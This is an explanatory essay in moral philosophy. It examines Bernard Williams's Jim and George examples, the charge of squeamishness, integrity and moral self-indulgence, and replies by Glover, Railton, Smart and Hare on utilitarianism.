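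The charge therefore seems unable to persuade anyone. If Jim is not a utilitarian, he wants to know whether shooting is wrong, and he cannot find out by treating his sense that it is wrong as mere discomfort. If he is a utilitarian, he has already given his horror almost no weight beside nineteen lives, so the critic has nothing to add. Williams concludes that the critic is only inviting Jim to see the situation, including his own feelings, as a utilitarian would, and has not pointed to anything Jim overlooked.

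Many people are somewhere in between, and Williams allows that the charge may lead them to ask how seriously, and for what reasons, they think the act wrong. Some may find that they have no moral reason for their reluctance. A medical student who cannot bring herself to cut into a corpse, for example, may not think dissection is wrong, and if a friend calls her squeamish, she will probably agree. She can see the fault without accepting utilitarianism, so in her case the charge is fair.

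One could test whether Jim is like the student by offering each of them a pill that takes away the bad feeling. The student would swallow it and get on with her work. Jim might say that he would still think it wrong to shoot, and that the pill would only make doing wrong easier. The critic would then have to show that Jim is mistaken, which calling him squeamish does not do.

Utilitarians also cannot consistently call Jim's self-indulgence dishonourable, because that charge relies on an idea of honour that has no basis in a theory about welfare.

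Smart has a further problem with dismissing moral feelings. He thinks that ultimate moral principles express attitudes or feelings and are not discovered by a kind of intuition, and he recommends utilitarianism by appealing to a feeling he calls "generalized benevolence". Williams remarks in a footnote that if Smart is right about what principles express, it is an understatement to call Jim's feelings indications of what he thinks right and wrong, because they would be much closer to being his moral view. Smart therefore cannot object to Jim's horror merely because it is a feeling. He can say that Jim feels benevolence too, and that the horror will fade once Jim has cleared up some confusion or seen through his upbringing, but Smart accepts that such persuasion will not work on everyone.

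### From feelings to integrity

Williams admits that the charge can unnerve even someone who sees its limits. He thinks this is because most of us are at least partly non-utilitarian, and our moral relation to the world consists partly of our moral feelings and our sense of what we can and cannot "live with". On his view, someone who came to regard these feelings purely as a utilitarian would be treating them as events outside his moral self. He would lose his sense of moral identity and with it his integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

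Williams then extends the point from feelings to actions. A utilitarian has the general aim of making outcomes as good as possible, but that aim would be empty if nobody wanted anything else. People want food and comfort for themselves and their families, and they have tastes and intellectual interests. Some support a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, and others have a settled hatred of injustice, cruelty or killing. Williams calls the deepest of these concerns commitments. A utilitarian should be glad that people have them, since people deeply involved in something outside themselves may well be happier and less likely to break down or commit suicide. But someone with a commitment pursues the cause rather than happiness, and any happiness he gets comes from that pursuit.

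If the utilitarian sum goes against George's commitment, the utilitarian will say that he has already counted the satisfaction George would get from staying out of weapons research, and that it was too small. Williams finds this a reasonable answer for many sorts of projects. But he thinks it absurd to expect a man to give up something he has built his life around, especially when the sum came out as it did because of what other people want. The case for George taking the job would be weaker without his zealous rival, and nobody would be asking Jim to shoot if Pedro had no intention of shooting. Williams says that utilitarianism turns the agent into a channel between everyone's projects and the best outcome, which is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

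George's example is less clear than this suggests. If he only wants there to be less research into such weapons, taking the job will do more for his cause than refusing it, so the utilitarian is asking him to act on his commitment. His integrity is at risk only if he is also committed to taking no part in the work. Many opponents of such research probably have both commitments, and the older chemist would say that George should give up the less important one. Williams needs to explain why keeping out of the work should matter so much to George when it does nothing to reduce the research.

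Philosophers disagree about what kind of objection Williams was making. R.M. Hare, a utilitarian at Oxford, thought Williams meant that utilitarianism gives Jim and George the wrong advice. Nikhil Venkatesh points out that Williams rejected this interpretation. Venkatesh takes the objection to be psychological, that people who accept utilitarianism cannot really be committed to their projects. Other interpreters had said Williams was worried about people becoming alienated from their deepest desires, but Marshall (2025), in a master's thesis, argues that he was worried about alienation from their own ethical judgements about their projects and relationships. Marshall's reading fits the passage on squeamishness well, because Jim's horror matters there as the expression of a judgement.

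### What Jim should do

Williams still thinks that Jim should probably shoot, though he does not argue for this at length. He denies that Jim could reach this conclusion by asking only a utilitarian's questions. Jim has to begin by taking seriously the distinction between killing someone and doing something that leads another person to kill them, and then ask why the distinction seems less important here than in George's case.

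Williams suggests that a powerful objection to killing people may largely be an objection to their being killed, in which case Jim has a reason to shoot as well as a reason not to. He also suggests that it may matter that the captives are standing in front of Jim. George's weapons may never harm anyone, and if they do, the victims will be strangers somewhere else.

Williams says that to reach a well-grounded decision, Jim should try to understand his reactions rather than discount them or simply add them to the sum. But Jim is unlikely to have time, and Williams adds that it might not even be decent to stand there reasoning systematically about the value of life. He may instead simply respond to the captives' presence. Williams suspects that it is often an exceedingly good thing that people act this way.

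So one could accept everything Williams says in defence of Jim's horror and still tell Jim to shoot. The remaining disagreement with the utilitarian is about how hard the choice ought to be. *On the Wrong Track*, a paper on moral psychology, takes this to be the purpose of the example, and adds that most healthy people do find such choices difficult in the way Williams described, unlike some patients with brain damage. It cites experiments in which people who chose to sacrifice one person to save several had strong emotional reactions afterwards, and others in which such choices were associated with guilt. These people evidently did not see their feelings as an obstacle they had overcome. That does not prove they were right to feel guilty, but it makes Williams's description of the choice more believable than one that treats the distress as just another bad consequence to weigh.

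### "I can't"

Jim might answer the captain by saying "I can't". Twenty years after telling the story, Williams (1993) discussed what people mean by such words in *Moral Incapacity*. He was interested in incapacities that express a person's moral life, the kind we have in mind when we say, usually in praise, that somebody was not capable of doing a certain thing. He had already argued in 1981 that incapacities can partly make up a person's character as well as set limits to it.

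A man on a high diving board may decide to jump and then find that his legs will not move, so that his incapacity prevents him from doing what he has decided to do. When Jim says "I can't", he may mean that he has considered shooting and found that he is not someone who could do it. In that case his words are his decision, and nothing is preventing him from carrying it out.

For a utilitarian, this still leaves him the option. The American philosopher Peter Railton defends consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) counts an act as available to a person who would succeed in doing it if he tried. By this test the man on the diving board cannot jump, but Jim can shoot, because the gun would go off if he tried to fire it. Oddly, Jim would then have a better excuse if his hand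 froze on the trigger than if he refused out of settled character, although we would be more inclined to call him squeamish in the first case.

Being unable even to think of doing something may be a virtue, but Williams says it can also be a failing, such as a kind of feebleness. So even if "I can't" is a true and important statement about Jim, we can still ask whether it would be better if he could.

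### The bigot's revulsion

Suppose a nurse in Williams's prejudiced society refuses to treat patients from the minority. He feels revulsion when he has to touch them, and the revulsion expresses his judgement that it is wrong for people like him to serve people like them. His family brought him up to believe this, and he has built much of his life around it. If he came to regard the revulsion as mere discomfort, he would lose a good part of his moral identity. Everything Williams says about Jim's feelings seems true of the nurse's as well.

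So the fact that a feeling is part of someone's identity cannot show that he is right to act on it. Taylor and Gaita's *Integrity* describes one conception of integrity as honesty about one's own principles and loyalty to them. On this conception, we may dislike a man's principles and still admire the courage of his convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people ordinarily talk about integrity both as a relation a person has to himself and as something importantly connected with acting morally. The nurse may have integrity in that he is at one with himself, but he is not acting morally. *Integrity and Fragmentation* makes a similar criticism of Williams and the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, arguing that people need integrity for a good life but that commitment to their projects, however authentic, cannot by itself give their lives value.

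Williams can accept most of this. He says that considerations of integrity do not in themselves solve dilemmas like Jim's, and he could hardly think that identity settles the matter if he also thinks that Jim should probably shoot. His reply to the squeamishness charge still holds, in a more limited form. A sensible critic would tell the nurse that he is wrong about his patients, not that their needs outweigh his discomfort, which would imply that he could rightly refuse if his discomfort were greater. Jim is owed the same treatment, so someone who wants him to shoot should argue with his judgement that shooting is wrong.

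But the example weakens the claim about losing one's moral identity. For the nurse, losing it would be painful but also a great improvement. Railton notes that one would be better off alienated from some people, institutions and cultures. If alienation is bad only when the thing lost was worth having, we have to decide whether George's opposition to weapons research is worth having before we can object to a theory that would separate him from it. Most people would say it is, because they think there is something right about his view. The objection to utilitarianism then depends on the merits of his convictions as well as the fact that they are his.

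### Railton on alienation

Railton takes the problem of alienation seriously. He describes a model husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. John is fond of Anne and gets a lot of satisfaction from looking after her, but Railton thinks she might reasonably be hurt, because John seems to view her, their marriage and his own affection from a distance. In a similar example, a woman tells a grateful friend that she was only repaying what she owed. Her reasons are duty and reciprocity, so the problem is not peculiar to utilitarians.

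However, Railton does not think that people should avoid alienation at all costs. Strong affection can make a husband overprotective or lead a parent to favour one child, and a little distance from one's feelings may then be part of caring properly. Railton has a similar reply to Williams about the large commitments that shape a life. People often form these when young, under the influence of family, class or culture. Questioning them may be disorienting, but a person who never does so loses some autonomy. Railton adds that nobody has to question everything at once, and that someone can examine his basic commitments and come out with a set he has chosen for himself. The nurse obviously ought to do this. George perhaps should too, though he may still object to the job afterwards.

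Railton also thinks that a person can aim at the best results without always thinking about them. He compares such a person to a competitive tennis player who learns that his obsession with winning is spoiling his game. The player cultivates a devotion to the game itself, and he plays better and enjoys it more. His love of the game is real, although he would have given up the experiment if it had not worked. In the same way, someone who wants a happy life can become truly devoted to his friends, although he would reconsider if the friendships were making him miserable. Railton's consequentialist likewise acts out of love or loyalty, but would not live that way if it were incompatible with producing good results. Railton imagines another husband, Juan, who says he does things for his wife because he loves her, and who also has a wider moral outlook into which his marriage fits.

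Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply that this puts the problem in the wrong place. They think friendships differ from other relationships partly in the conditions under which people would end them. If Juan would give up his marriage whenever it stopped serving the general good, he has the wrong kind of commitment, even if he never thinks about the general good when he is with his wife. Railton might answer that all real commitments are conditional on something, and that a condition need not make a commitment fragile, since a friendship can survive many disappointments even if some things would end it.

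Whoever is right about friendship, Railton's approach seems to help George and Jim less than it helps Juan. Juan can go for years without asking whether his marriage is producing the best results. But an older chemist has just told George what will happen if he refuses the job, and Jim can see the captives. The condition attached to their commitments now applies, and they have to decide what to do.

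*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter on a website devoted to utilitarianism, describes another strategy, in which a utilitarian's concern for the general good already includes a direct concern for each individual. This suits Jim's case better. A utilitarian who shoots may want each captive to live, including the man he is about to kill, without thinking about a total. This answers the complaint that utilitarians care only about quantities of welfare, but it leaves open how Jim should treat the thought that he would be killing someone.

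### Ashford's reply and the charge of narcissism

Readers have often taken Williams to be complaining that utilitarianism is too demanding. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that in the present state of the world, any integrity worth having commits us to extremely demanding obligations on any plausible account of morality, including Williams's own. If someone thinks of himself as a decent person, and believes that decent people help others in desperate need when they easily can, then ignoring most of the need around him hardly fits his view of himself. If Ashford is right, Williams cannot blame utilitarianism alone for the conflict between morality and people's projects, since other moral theories will also produce it while so many people are in need.

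*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, a reply to Ashford, rejects the comparison between rescuing a particular person on the spot and a general duty to help humanity. If the comparison fails, a person can live with integrity without taking on such heavy obligations. But this does not help Jim much, because his case is one of rescuing particular people on the spot. His concern for the captives is also presumably as much a part of him as his horror of killing, so he may damage his integrity whichever choice he makes.

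Ashford's argument is less effective against Williams's complaint about how utilitarians count a person's convictions. Williams would still object to a theory that required very little of George but treated his opposition to weapons research as one satisfaction among others, to be outweighed when the others add up to more.

A harsher critic will say that it is narcissistic to discuss Jim's moral identity when twenty people are about to die. Williams's own remarks give this critic some support. He says that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives, "quite properly", have no interest in Jim's. In a footnote he adds that his argument raises questions about the value of pride, and that outside Christianity, humility that goes beyond an accurate opinion of oneself can only mean subservience to other people and their projects.

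The rebuttal is that Jim need not be thinking about his integrity at all. Williams says that commitments are to things such as a person, a cause or an institution. If Jim hates killing, he is thinking of the man against the wall and what a bullet would do to him. Williams is the one who brings up integrity, when he describes what would happen to Jim if he learned to regard his hatred of killing as one more discomfort. A loving father does not look after his children in order to remain a loving father, but a philosopher may still object to a theory that would stop the father from being one. People usually gain integrity, like happiness, by caring about something else.

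This clears Jim of narcissism only if he is thinking about the captive. Some people who refuse to do terrible things are thinking about themselves, and Williams's later essay on moral self-indulgence is about them. If Jim's main concern when he saw the twenty captives was to preserve his own integrity, their relatives would have a second reason to reproach him.

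## When refusing is moral self-indulgence

Two years after Williams published the story of Jim, Jonathan Glover argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that people who refuse as Jim might are too fond of their own purity. The paper is about people who take part in something bad and excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have done it anyway. Glover accepts this excuse when the bad side effects of taking part are too small to matter. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, summarizes his position as the view that an action isn't wrong if it would genuinely make no difference.

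### The Solzhenitsyn principle

People who dislike that conclusion could fall back on absolute prohibitions, such as never working on chemical weapons. Glover thinks the list would have to be enormous, and that nobody has explained how to decide what goes on it. He spends longer on an idea from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary brave person can at least refuse to take part in a lie. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me", in the English version quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *What can truth do in world like this*.

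Glover calls the general form of this thought the Solzhenitsyn principle. Someone who holds it can care about consequences, and may refuse to take part because he thinks the result would be bad. But he asks what will come about through him, whereas an act-utilitarian asks what will come about altogether. When the two questions have different answers, a strict consequentialist will complain that the person refusing is keeping his hands clean and that other people will probably suffer for it. Glover thinks anyone who ranks his own feelings or purity so highly has too much regard for himself.

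He illustrates the fault with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman dies and lands in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was giving a beggar an onion from her garden, so God tells her guardian angel to hold out the onion and pull her to paradise. Other sinners grab hold to get out with her. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, not theirs, and the onion breaks.

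For Solzhenitsyn, the two questions may well have had the same answer. He ran the risk himself, and Glover thinks the good his example did in Russia was clearly worth it even in consequentialist terms. But if Jim refuses, the captives are killed while he loses little. People who admire the words "not through me" are probably thinking of cases like Solzhenitsyn's, in which the speaker is the one likely to suffer.

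Glover thinks only some people who refuse are like the old woman in the onion story. He imagines Jim, the traveller in Williams's story, explaining his refusal in two ways. If Jim says that he just can't bring himself to shoot, Glover sees a splendid trait of character that has too strong a hold on him. If Jim says that he read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before his trip, and so knows he should keep his integrity even if nineteen people die, Glover thinks the onion story applies. The joke is a little unfair, because Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot. Glover thinks the decision is wrong in both cases, but he sees love of one's own virtue only in the second.

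Glover also finds limits to Williams's 1973 reply that someone who discounts his moral feelings loses his integrity. A person horrified to hear of medical experiments on animals may consider what they contribute to research and decide that his first reaction was excessive. Glover sees no loss of integrity in that. He also doubts that moral feelings are easy to tell from others. An atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty about missing church, and the guilt may feel exactly like a believer's, but he is surely right to ignore it.

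### An accusation about motives

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams argues that anyone who calls Jim self-indulgent is accusing him of having a particular kind of motive. Knowingly acting against utility for moral reasons is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify the accusation.

Someone who does what he takes to be his duty is not necessarily self-indulgent, even if the project does more harm than good. Suppose he acts bravely and dies in the attempt. He may be rash or foolish, but it would be odd to call him self-indulgent, and Williams thinks this may be partly because he lost his own life.

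Williams argues that a person can be morally self-indulgent even when acting for utilitarian reasons. He describes a man who abandons somebody who depended on him, for the sake of the general welfare. Suppose, for example, that the man stops looking after his disabled brother so that he can give all his time to famine relief. His calculation may be correct, but we might still suspect him of moral self-indulgence.

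We might be suspicious because he doesn't seem to care much about the people he is helping. This can't simply mean that he doesn't know who they are, since someone who works to protect future people from radiation will never know who they are either, and may be acting honourably. Williams says the suspicion is that other people matter less to him than the fact that he cares about them, and that a flattering picture of himself as a good utilitarian moves him more than anyone's needs do, including his brother's.

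Utilitarians can themselves be guilty of the moral self-indulgence they accuse others of. Williams thinks this is easy to miss because utilitarianism sounds like pure concern for others, with the agent only one person among many. But a person can accept a theory that gives him almost no weight and still be moved mainly by how well applying it reflects on him.

### Tristan and Isolde

The same contrast exists outside morality. In the medieval legend, Tristan falls in love with Isolde, who is to marry his uncle the king. Williams distinguishes a man who acts against the general good out of his great love for Isolde from one who does so out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. The first man is thinking about Isolde, while the second needs her for the part he wants to play, and another woman might do as well if the story were equally good. Even selfishness has two forms, since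 a man can grab things because he wants them or because he likes to see himself as someone who grabs things. Williams thinks the second form is unlikely to be nicer, though it may be "a bit grander".

A first-order motive concerns something in the world, such as a person in need, while a second-order motive concerns the agent's own motives or character. Williams thinks a person becomes morally self-indulgent when concern for his own generosity or loyalty replaces the generosity or loyalty itself.

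Williams doesn't condemn every thought about oneself. A brave person may be encouraged by knowing that he is brave, though with some other virtues (modesty seems an obvious example) such knowledge tends to destroy the motive. Someone may also ask what a generous person would do and then do it. Williams finds this a strange way to deliberate, but not a self-indulgent one, because the person is thinking of an imaginary ideal person's generosity. The self-indulgent man thinks about how his own generosity will express itself, when he should be thinking about what somebody needs, and he enjoys the thought. A generous man may also feel pleasure, but he takes it in how things will be for the person he helps.

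Non-utilitarians can also recognise moral self-indulgence as a fault. Williams thinks that any morality, and any sane life, depends on distinguishing concern for oneself from concern for others, and the self-indulgent man puts the first where the second should be. This fault also affects what he does. If a friend needs someone to sit with him every Tuesday for a year, a man mainly interested in his own generosity is likely to find a more striking way to help.

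Williams suggests that a generous man's reasoning starts from something like "I want to help", and not usually from the premise "I am a generous man". A refusal is therefore suspicious if it depends on a premise about the refuser's own character.

### Integrity and "not through me"

This seems to create a problem for Williams, who emphasized integrity in his reply about squeamishness. If integrity were a motive, a person acting from it would seem to be thinking only about himself, and the charge of moral self-indulgence would fit him.

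Williams answers that integrity is an admirable human property but not a motive, and perhaps not a virtue at all. Generosity is a virtue that supplies a motive. Courage and self-control do not supply one, but they enable people to act well on the motives they have. Integrity does neither. On Williams's account, someone shows integrity when he acts from the dispositions that are most deeply his own and has the virtues, such as courage, that enable him to do so. He thinks about whatever he cares about, not about his own integrity, so parents can't teach a child integrity directly. They can bring the child up to care for something and to have the strength to live accordingly.

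Taylor and Gaita's *Integrity* similarly describes a person of integrity as someone who "keeps his inmost self intact" and whose life is all of a piece. This could be a description of what he is like or a task he sets himself. On Williams's view, it should be read as a description, because anyone who made a project of keeping his inmost self intact would be open to the charge of self-indulgence.

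The words "not through me" are obviously about the speaker. Williams agrees that someone who says them has taken a step away from simply acting on his feelings, but he denies that they express any motive. A person motivated not to do something himself must have some other motive for not doing it, and we can't tell from the words what it is.

Someone who refuses to kill may fear pollution, as though killing would leave a stain on him. If so, people may fairly accuse him of cowardice when other lives depend on his decision. Or he may be proud. He could do the act, but he doesn't want to, and he refuses to let another person make him do it by supplying him with reasons. Williams thinks that in a case like Jim's, where innocent people's lives are among the reasons, pride alone would be arbitrary self-assertion and not an adequate motive.

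Jim might also refuse to let the captain's threats force him into killing while having other motives, such as horror at what he would be doing to the man. He would then sound much like the proud man, but he would be doing more than asserting his independence.

Williams says in a footnote that Glover chose a good name for "not through me", but that the thought is not a principle. If Williams is right, Glover has not refuted everyone who says these words. Some may have good reasons, which a critic would have to examine case by case.

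### A test for self-indulgent refusals

Williams does not offer a test for moral self-indulgence, and he warns that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work, in other people or in oneself. But his essay suggests some questions one could ask about anyone who refuses:

1. Does he have a reason for refusing that is not about himself?
2. Would he still refuse if he could keep his picture of himself, and other people's good opinion, without doing so?
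3. What does he do for the people his refusal will harm?
4. Who pays for the refusal?

The first question is enough to identify the man who read the article, but few people are so frank, and a vain man may sincerely believe that he is thinking of the victims. The second can be answered by imagining that everyone will misremember the decision, so that if Jim shoots, he and everyone else will remember that he refused. This gives Jim no reason to shoot if he cares about the man in front of him, but it removes his reason to refuse if he mainly wants to think well of himself.

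However, someone who wants to *be* pure, and not just to feel pure, would refuse despite the false memory. He is like a driver who has knocked down a cyclist and asks whether it was his fault before he asks whether the cyclist is hurt. The third question is more likely to identify him, because someone who cares about the captives will at least plead with the captain, and will probably be desperate to do anything short of killing that might help them. If Jim declines politely and goes back to his plants, it is hard to believe that he was thinking about the man against the wall.

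If a person sacrifices something by refusing, that is evidence that he isn't being self-indulgent. Suppose 100 scientists say they are against weapons research, of whom 50 care mainly about its victims and 50 mainly about their own image. If they lose nothing by refusing a weapons job, all 100 will refuse, and we learn nothing about their motives. If they lose their careers, perhaps 40 of the first group and 10 of the second will still refuse, so 80% of the refusers will care mainly about the victims and 20% mainly about their image. Williams similarly thinks a person can make a sacrifice while admiring his own virtue, but that there is less room for it.

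George's refusal is not self-indulgent, though this is harder to show than one might expect. He says that he opposes research into chemical and biological warfare, which is not a reason about himself. But taking the job would slow the research down, so he also needs a reason for not doing the work with his own hands. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes such a reason in *War and Massacre*, which contrasts utilitarianism, which gives priority to what will happen, with absolutism, which gives priority to what one is doing. He thinks that when one option is to do something terrible to another person, the question is no longer merely which outcome would be worse. George could say that he would be spending his days working out how to poison people, and that he won't do that to anybody.

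If this is his reason, he would not be tempted to take the job even if he could then falsely remember refusing it. We would also expect him to keep opposing the research, and perhaps try to talk his rival out of it. He bears much of the hardship of staying unemployed, but his wife and children suffer too, and his wife doesn't share his objection. His sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of his motive than it would be if he lived alone.

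Another chemist, Gerald, has the same qualifications, family and job offer as George. Most of his friends are against weapons research, and as he listens to the older chemist he is already thinking about how he will tell them he turned the job down. If nobody would ever hear of it, he would probably accept. Afterwards he never asks how the research is going, and he is rather annoyed to hear that another candidate refused a better offer. Gerald's refusal has the same effect on the research as George's, and he may explain it in the same words.

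Gerald's interest in what his friends think is ordinary vanity. The fault Williams describes can be entirely private, so Gerald would still have it if he told nobody and went home to admire himself. A third chemist would have it too if he took the job because he liked to think of himself as tough enough to do unpleasant things for the greater good. An act-utilitarian would approve of his choice, but this chemist would be as self-indulgent as Gerald.

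Most real people are probably somewhere between George and Gerald. Williams allows that people may need some self-esteem to acquire and keep good motives, so a little satisfaction at having refused doesn't prove that the refusal was self-indulgent. The important question is whether the person would have refused without that satisfaction.

### What the victims lose

Suppose Jim refuses and passes the test because he is thinking only of the man he would have to shoot. He pleads with the captain until the shooting starts, but twenty people die. Their relatives could accept this account of his motives and still reply that the captives needed him to shoot.

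Glover warns against confusing judgements of actions with judgements of people. We admire Solzhenitsyn, so we easily assume that acting on his principle is right. But unless we are narrow-minded, we admire people who act on all sorts of moral views, and we can't think all those views are correct. Likewise, Jim may refuse from a good motive, and so not be morally self-indulgent, but still be wrong to refuse.

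Some critics direct the complaint about clean hands at moral theories rather than people's motives. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) discusses the objection that a deontologist who will not break a moral constraint to prevent a catastrophe is putting her own "moral purity" first. It argues that deontologists should not base such constraints on agent-relative value, the value something has from a particular person's point of view. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, thinks that a theory of constraints needs something like the doctrine of double effect to escape a similar charge. Under this doctrine, harming someone as a means to an end is harder to justify than causing harm only as a side effect. Nye rejects the common interpretation of the doctrine as a requirement to avoid acting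 with certain intentions.

A theory can give each person a special responsibility for what he does without making him self-absorbed. Parents think they should look after their own children in particular, and those who do so are usually thinking about the children. But it is easier to see why a child needs a parent who feels this way than why it should matter to a captive whether Jim or Pedro shoots him.

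The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* compares two cases in which Maria must choose between her own life and Wilfred's. In the first, she can save herself only by running him over, which seems wrong even though she will otherwise die. In the second, she can save herself by not rescuing him, which seems permissible. Yet Wilfred does not care whether she kills him or lets him die, because either way he loses his life and everyone he loves. Carlsmith thinks that if the difference between doing and allowing harm mattered in itself, it ought to reflect something the victim has reason to care about, and he can't find any such thing.

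One might reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, and that Maria wrongs him only if she runs him over. Carlsmith finds this close to circular, since the question was why running him over wrongs him and letting him die does not. Some non-consequentialists would say that Wilfred has a stronger claim against being killed than against being left to die. Carlsmith thinks this turns morality into a set of rules with no connection to what matters to anyone. He doesn't object to every non-consequentialist view. He thinks special duties to family and friends are easier to justify, because people have reason to care about those relationships. He also leaves room for a practical defence of the distinction between doing and allowing, based on how people can best live together.

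His argument applies especially strongly to Jim. Maria's choice is between two lives, whereas the captive whom Jim would shoot will die either way, and the other nineteen will live only if Jim fires. One could object that people care how they die, and that many would rather die in an accident than be killed by a friend. But Jim is a stranger to the captives, and if he refuses because of what he would be doing to one of them, as in Nagel's account, he must still take into account that they are begging him to accept.

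Williams's essay doesn't answer this objection, and he didn't write it to show that Jim should refuse. If Williams is right about motives, a utilitarian can't infer that Jim is self-indulgent from his refusal or from the words "not through me". He needs evidence about what Jim was thinking or what Jim did for the captives. Without it, he can still say that Jim made a terrible mistake, but he has to argue about killing and letting die, which the charge of self-indulgence allowed him to skip. Glover's remark about the man who can't bring himself to shoot is therefore fairer than his onion story, but it commits Glover to saying that nineteen people died because of a splendid trait of character.

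## Whether a utilitarian should want people to be squeamish

Smart had already put himself in a similar position in the last section of his half of Smart and Williams. He discusses a case devised by the philosopher H.J. McCloskey, in which a small-town sheriff can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man.

Smart points out that in real life somebody might discover that the sheriff framed the man, and the loss of respect for the law could do more harm than the riots. McCloskey therefore stipulates that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Smart admits that McCloskey can always strengthen the story until a utilitarian has to say that the sheriff must frame the man. Against rule-utilitarians, McCloskey argues that an unjust system of punishment might also be more useful than a just one. Rawls's doubts about telishment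 partly answer this, but they depend on how real officials behave, and McCloskey can change that part of the story too.

McCloskey wrote that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was "happy" to accept this result. Smart protests that he isn't happy about it. He hopes such a case will never arise, and thinks a utilitarian can consistently hope so, since injustice causes misery and is at best the lesser of two evils. But he also dislikes the alternative, that one must sometimes let hundreds of people die painfully.

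He then says that we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame the scapegoat, even if he was right to do it. His "toughness and lack of squeamishness" would make him dangerous. People have selfish tendencies as well as benevolent ones, and if he were ever tempted to do wrong, he might do something terrible. So a utilitarian who remembers how weak people are might prefer to be someone who couldn't always do the right utilitarian act, and might want the people around him to be too squeamish to do it in such extreme cases.

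Whether this preference is sensible depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose that one sheriff in 10,000 ever faces McCloskey's choice, and that framing the man would kill him but save 300 others. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 will at some point have a selfish reason to frame somebody, such as protecting a friend, and that half of them would do it if they weren't squeamish. Unsqueamish sheriffs would then save a net 299 lives in the riot and execute 50 innocent people for selfish reasons, so a utilitarian should want sheriffs not to be squeamish. But if 1,000 of them were tempted and half gave in, 500 innocent people would die, and the utilitarian should want sheriffs to be squeamish.

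On these assumptions, squeamishness is worth having if it prevents more than 299 wrongful executions for every riot it fails to prevent. That condition doesn't seem hard to meet. Officials often have bad reasons for framing people, but it is hard to think of one who had the evidence McCloskey gives his sheriff. The calculation also leaves out the harm done when people discover a selfish frame-up.

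Smart says elsewhere in the section that utilitarians are, in his "untutored" observation, unusually trustworthy people. This need not conflict with his fear of the tough sheriff, because perhaps most utilitarians are more squeamish than their theory would lead one to expect. Smart expected that he would keep the desert-island promise himself.

### Right acts and good people

Smart judges acts and people separately, so he can say both that the sheriff did right and that we should fear him. He calls a person good if they act more beneficially than average, and a motive good if it generally leads to beneficial acts. A good person can still do something wrong. In Smart's example, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river to save a drowning person, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks the rescue was wrong because of its results, but he would praise the man and perhaps give him a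 medal, since the desire to save lives usually leads people to act rightly.

Sidgwick distinguished the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising it, and Smart illustrates the distinction with a sailor who captures the commander of an enemy submarine. If the sailor's side is fighting a just war, the commander's skill and courage have done only harm. The sailor should still treat him with honour, because the sailor's own men will then want to be as brave and skilful. Conversely, a blacksmith who left out a horseshoe nail and so caused the loss of a kingdom did something very wrong by Smart's standard, but it would be pointless to blame him much. He could not have known what depended on the nail, and too much blame might make him so nervous that he shod more horses badly.

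Suppose McCloskey's sheriff refuses to frame the man and 300 people die. Smart has to say that the sheriff acted wrongly. But if the townspeople blame him, they will make other officials more willing to frame people, and those officials will mostly do it when they shouldn't. A utilitarian might do better to praise this sheriff, and to condemn one who framed the man and was found out, even though he thinks the first acted wrongly and the second rightly. Smart accepts that utilitarians will sometimes have to do this, even when talking to one another.

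The same reasoning applies to calling Jim squeamish. That is also an act of blame, so by Smart's standards a utilitarian should do it only if it does some good. It might do some good while the captives are still alive and Jim could change his mind. Once they are dead, it is likely mainly to make other people a little more ashamed of not wanting to kill.

Smart also thinks there are very good utilitarian reasons to cultivate spontaneous affection, as when a man offers to wash the dishes because he sees that his wife is tired, without calculating anything. If we should cultivate affection because it usually leads people to do good, the same reasoning seems to support cultivating a horror of killing.

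### Hare's two levels

R.M. Hare developed this idea into a theory called two-level utilitarianism in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level of moral thought, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as not lying and not harming the innocent. They have feelings to match, so a well brought-up person who lies will feel guilty. At the critical level, people use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

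Hare describes two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself, so he can always reason critically and doesn't need intuitions. The "prole", a name Hare takes from George Orwell, can't reason critically at all and has to rely on intuitions he gets from other people. Real people are a mix of the two, in proportions that vary with the person and the occasion.

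Hare, much like Hooker, chooses principles by asking what would happen if people accepted them. But he remains an act-utilitarian about what is ultimately right, which he takes to be the act an archangel would choose. He thinks ordinary people should usually follow their intuitions, for the same reason that Smart's error-prone navigator should trust the almanac.

One of Hare's examples is a man who has promised to take his children on a picnic by the river in Oxford. A lifelong friend from Australia then turns up for the afternoon only and wants to see the colleges. Both duties hold at the intuitive level, so the man has to think critically to choose between them. He may decide to show his friend around, but he will feel bad about disappointing the children. Hare sees nothing irrational in that, and thinks someone who broke the promise without feeling bad would have had a worse upbringing.

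This helps answer the squeamishness charge, which depends on the claim that Jim's horror is irrational and does no good. A two-level utilitarian can say that a horror of killing innocent people does an enormous amount of good, and that Jim should still feel it after shooting, just as the father should still regret the picnic. The utilitarian would have reason to worry about Jim if he felt nothing.

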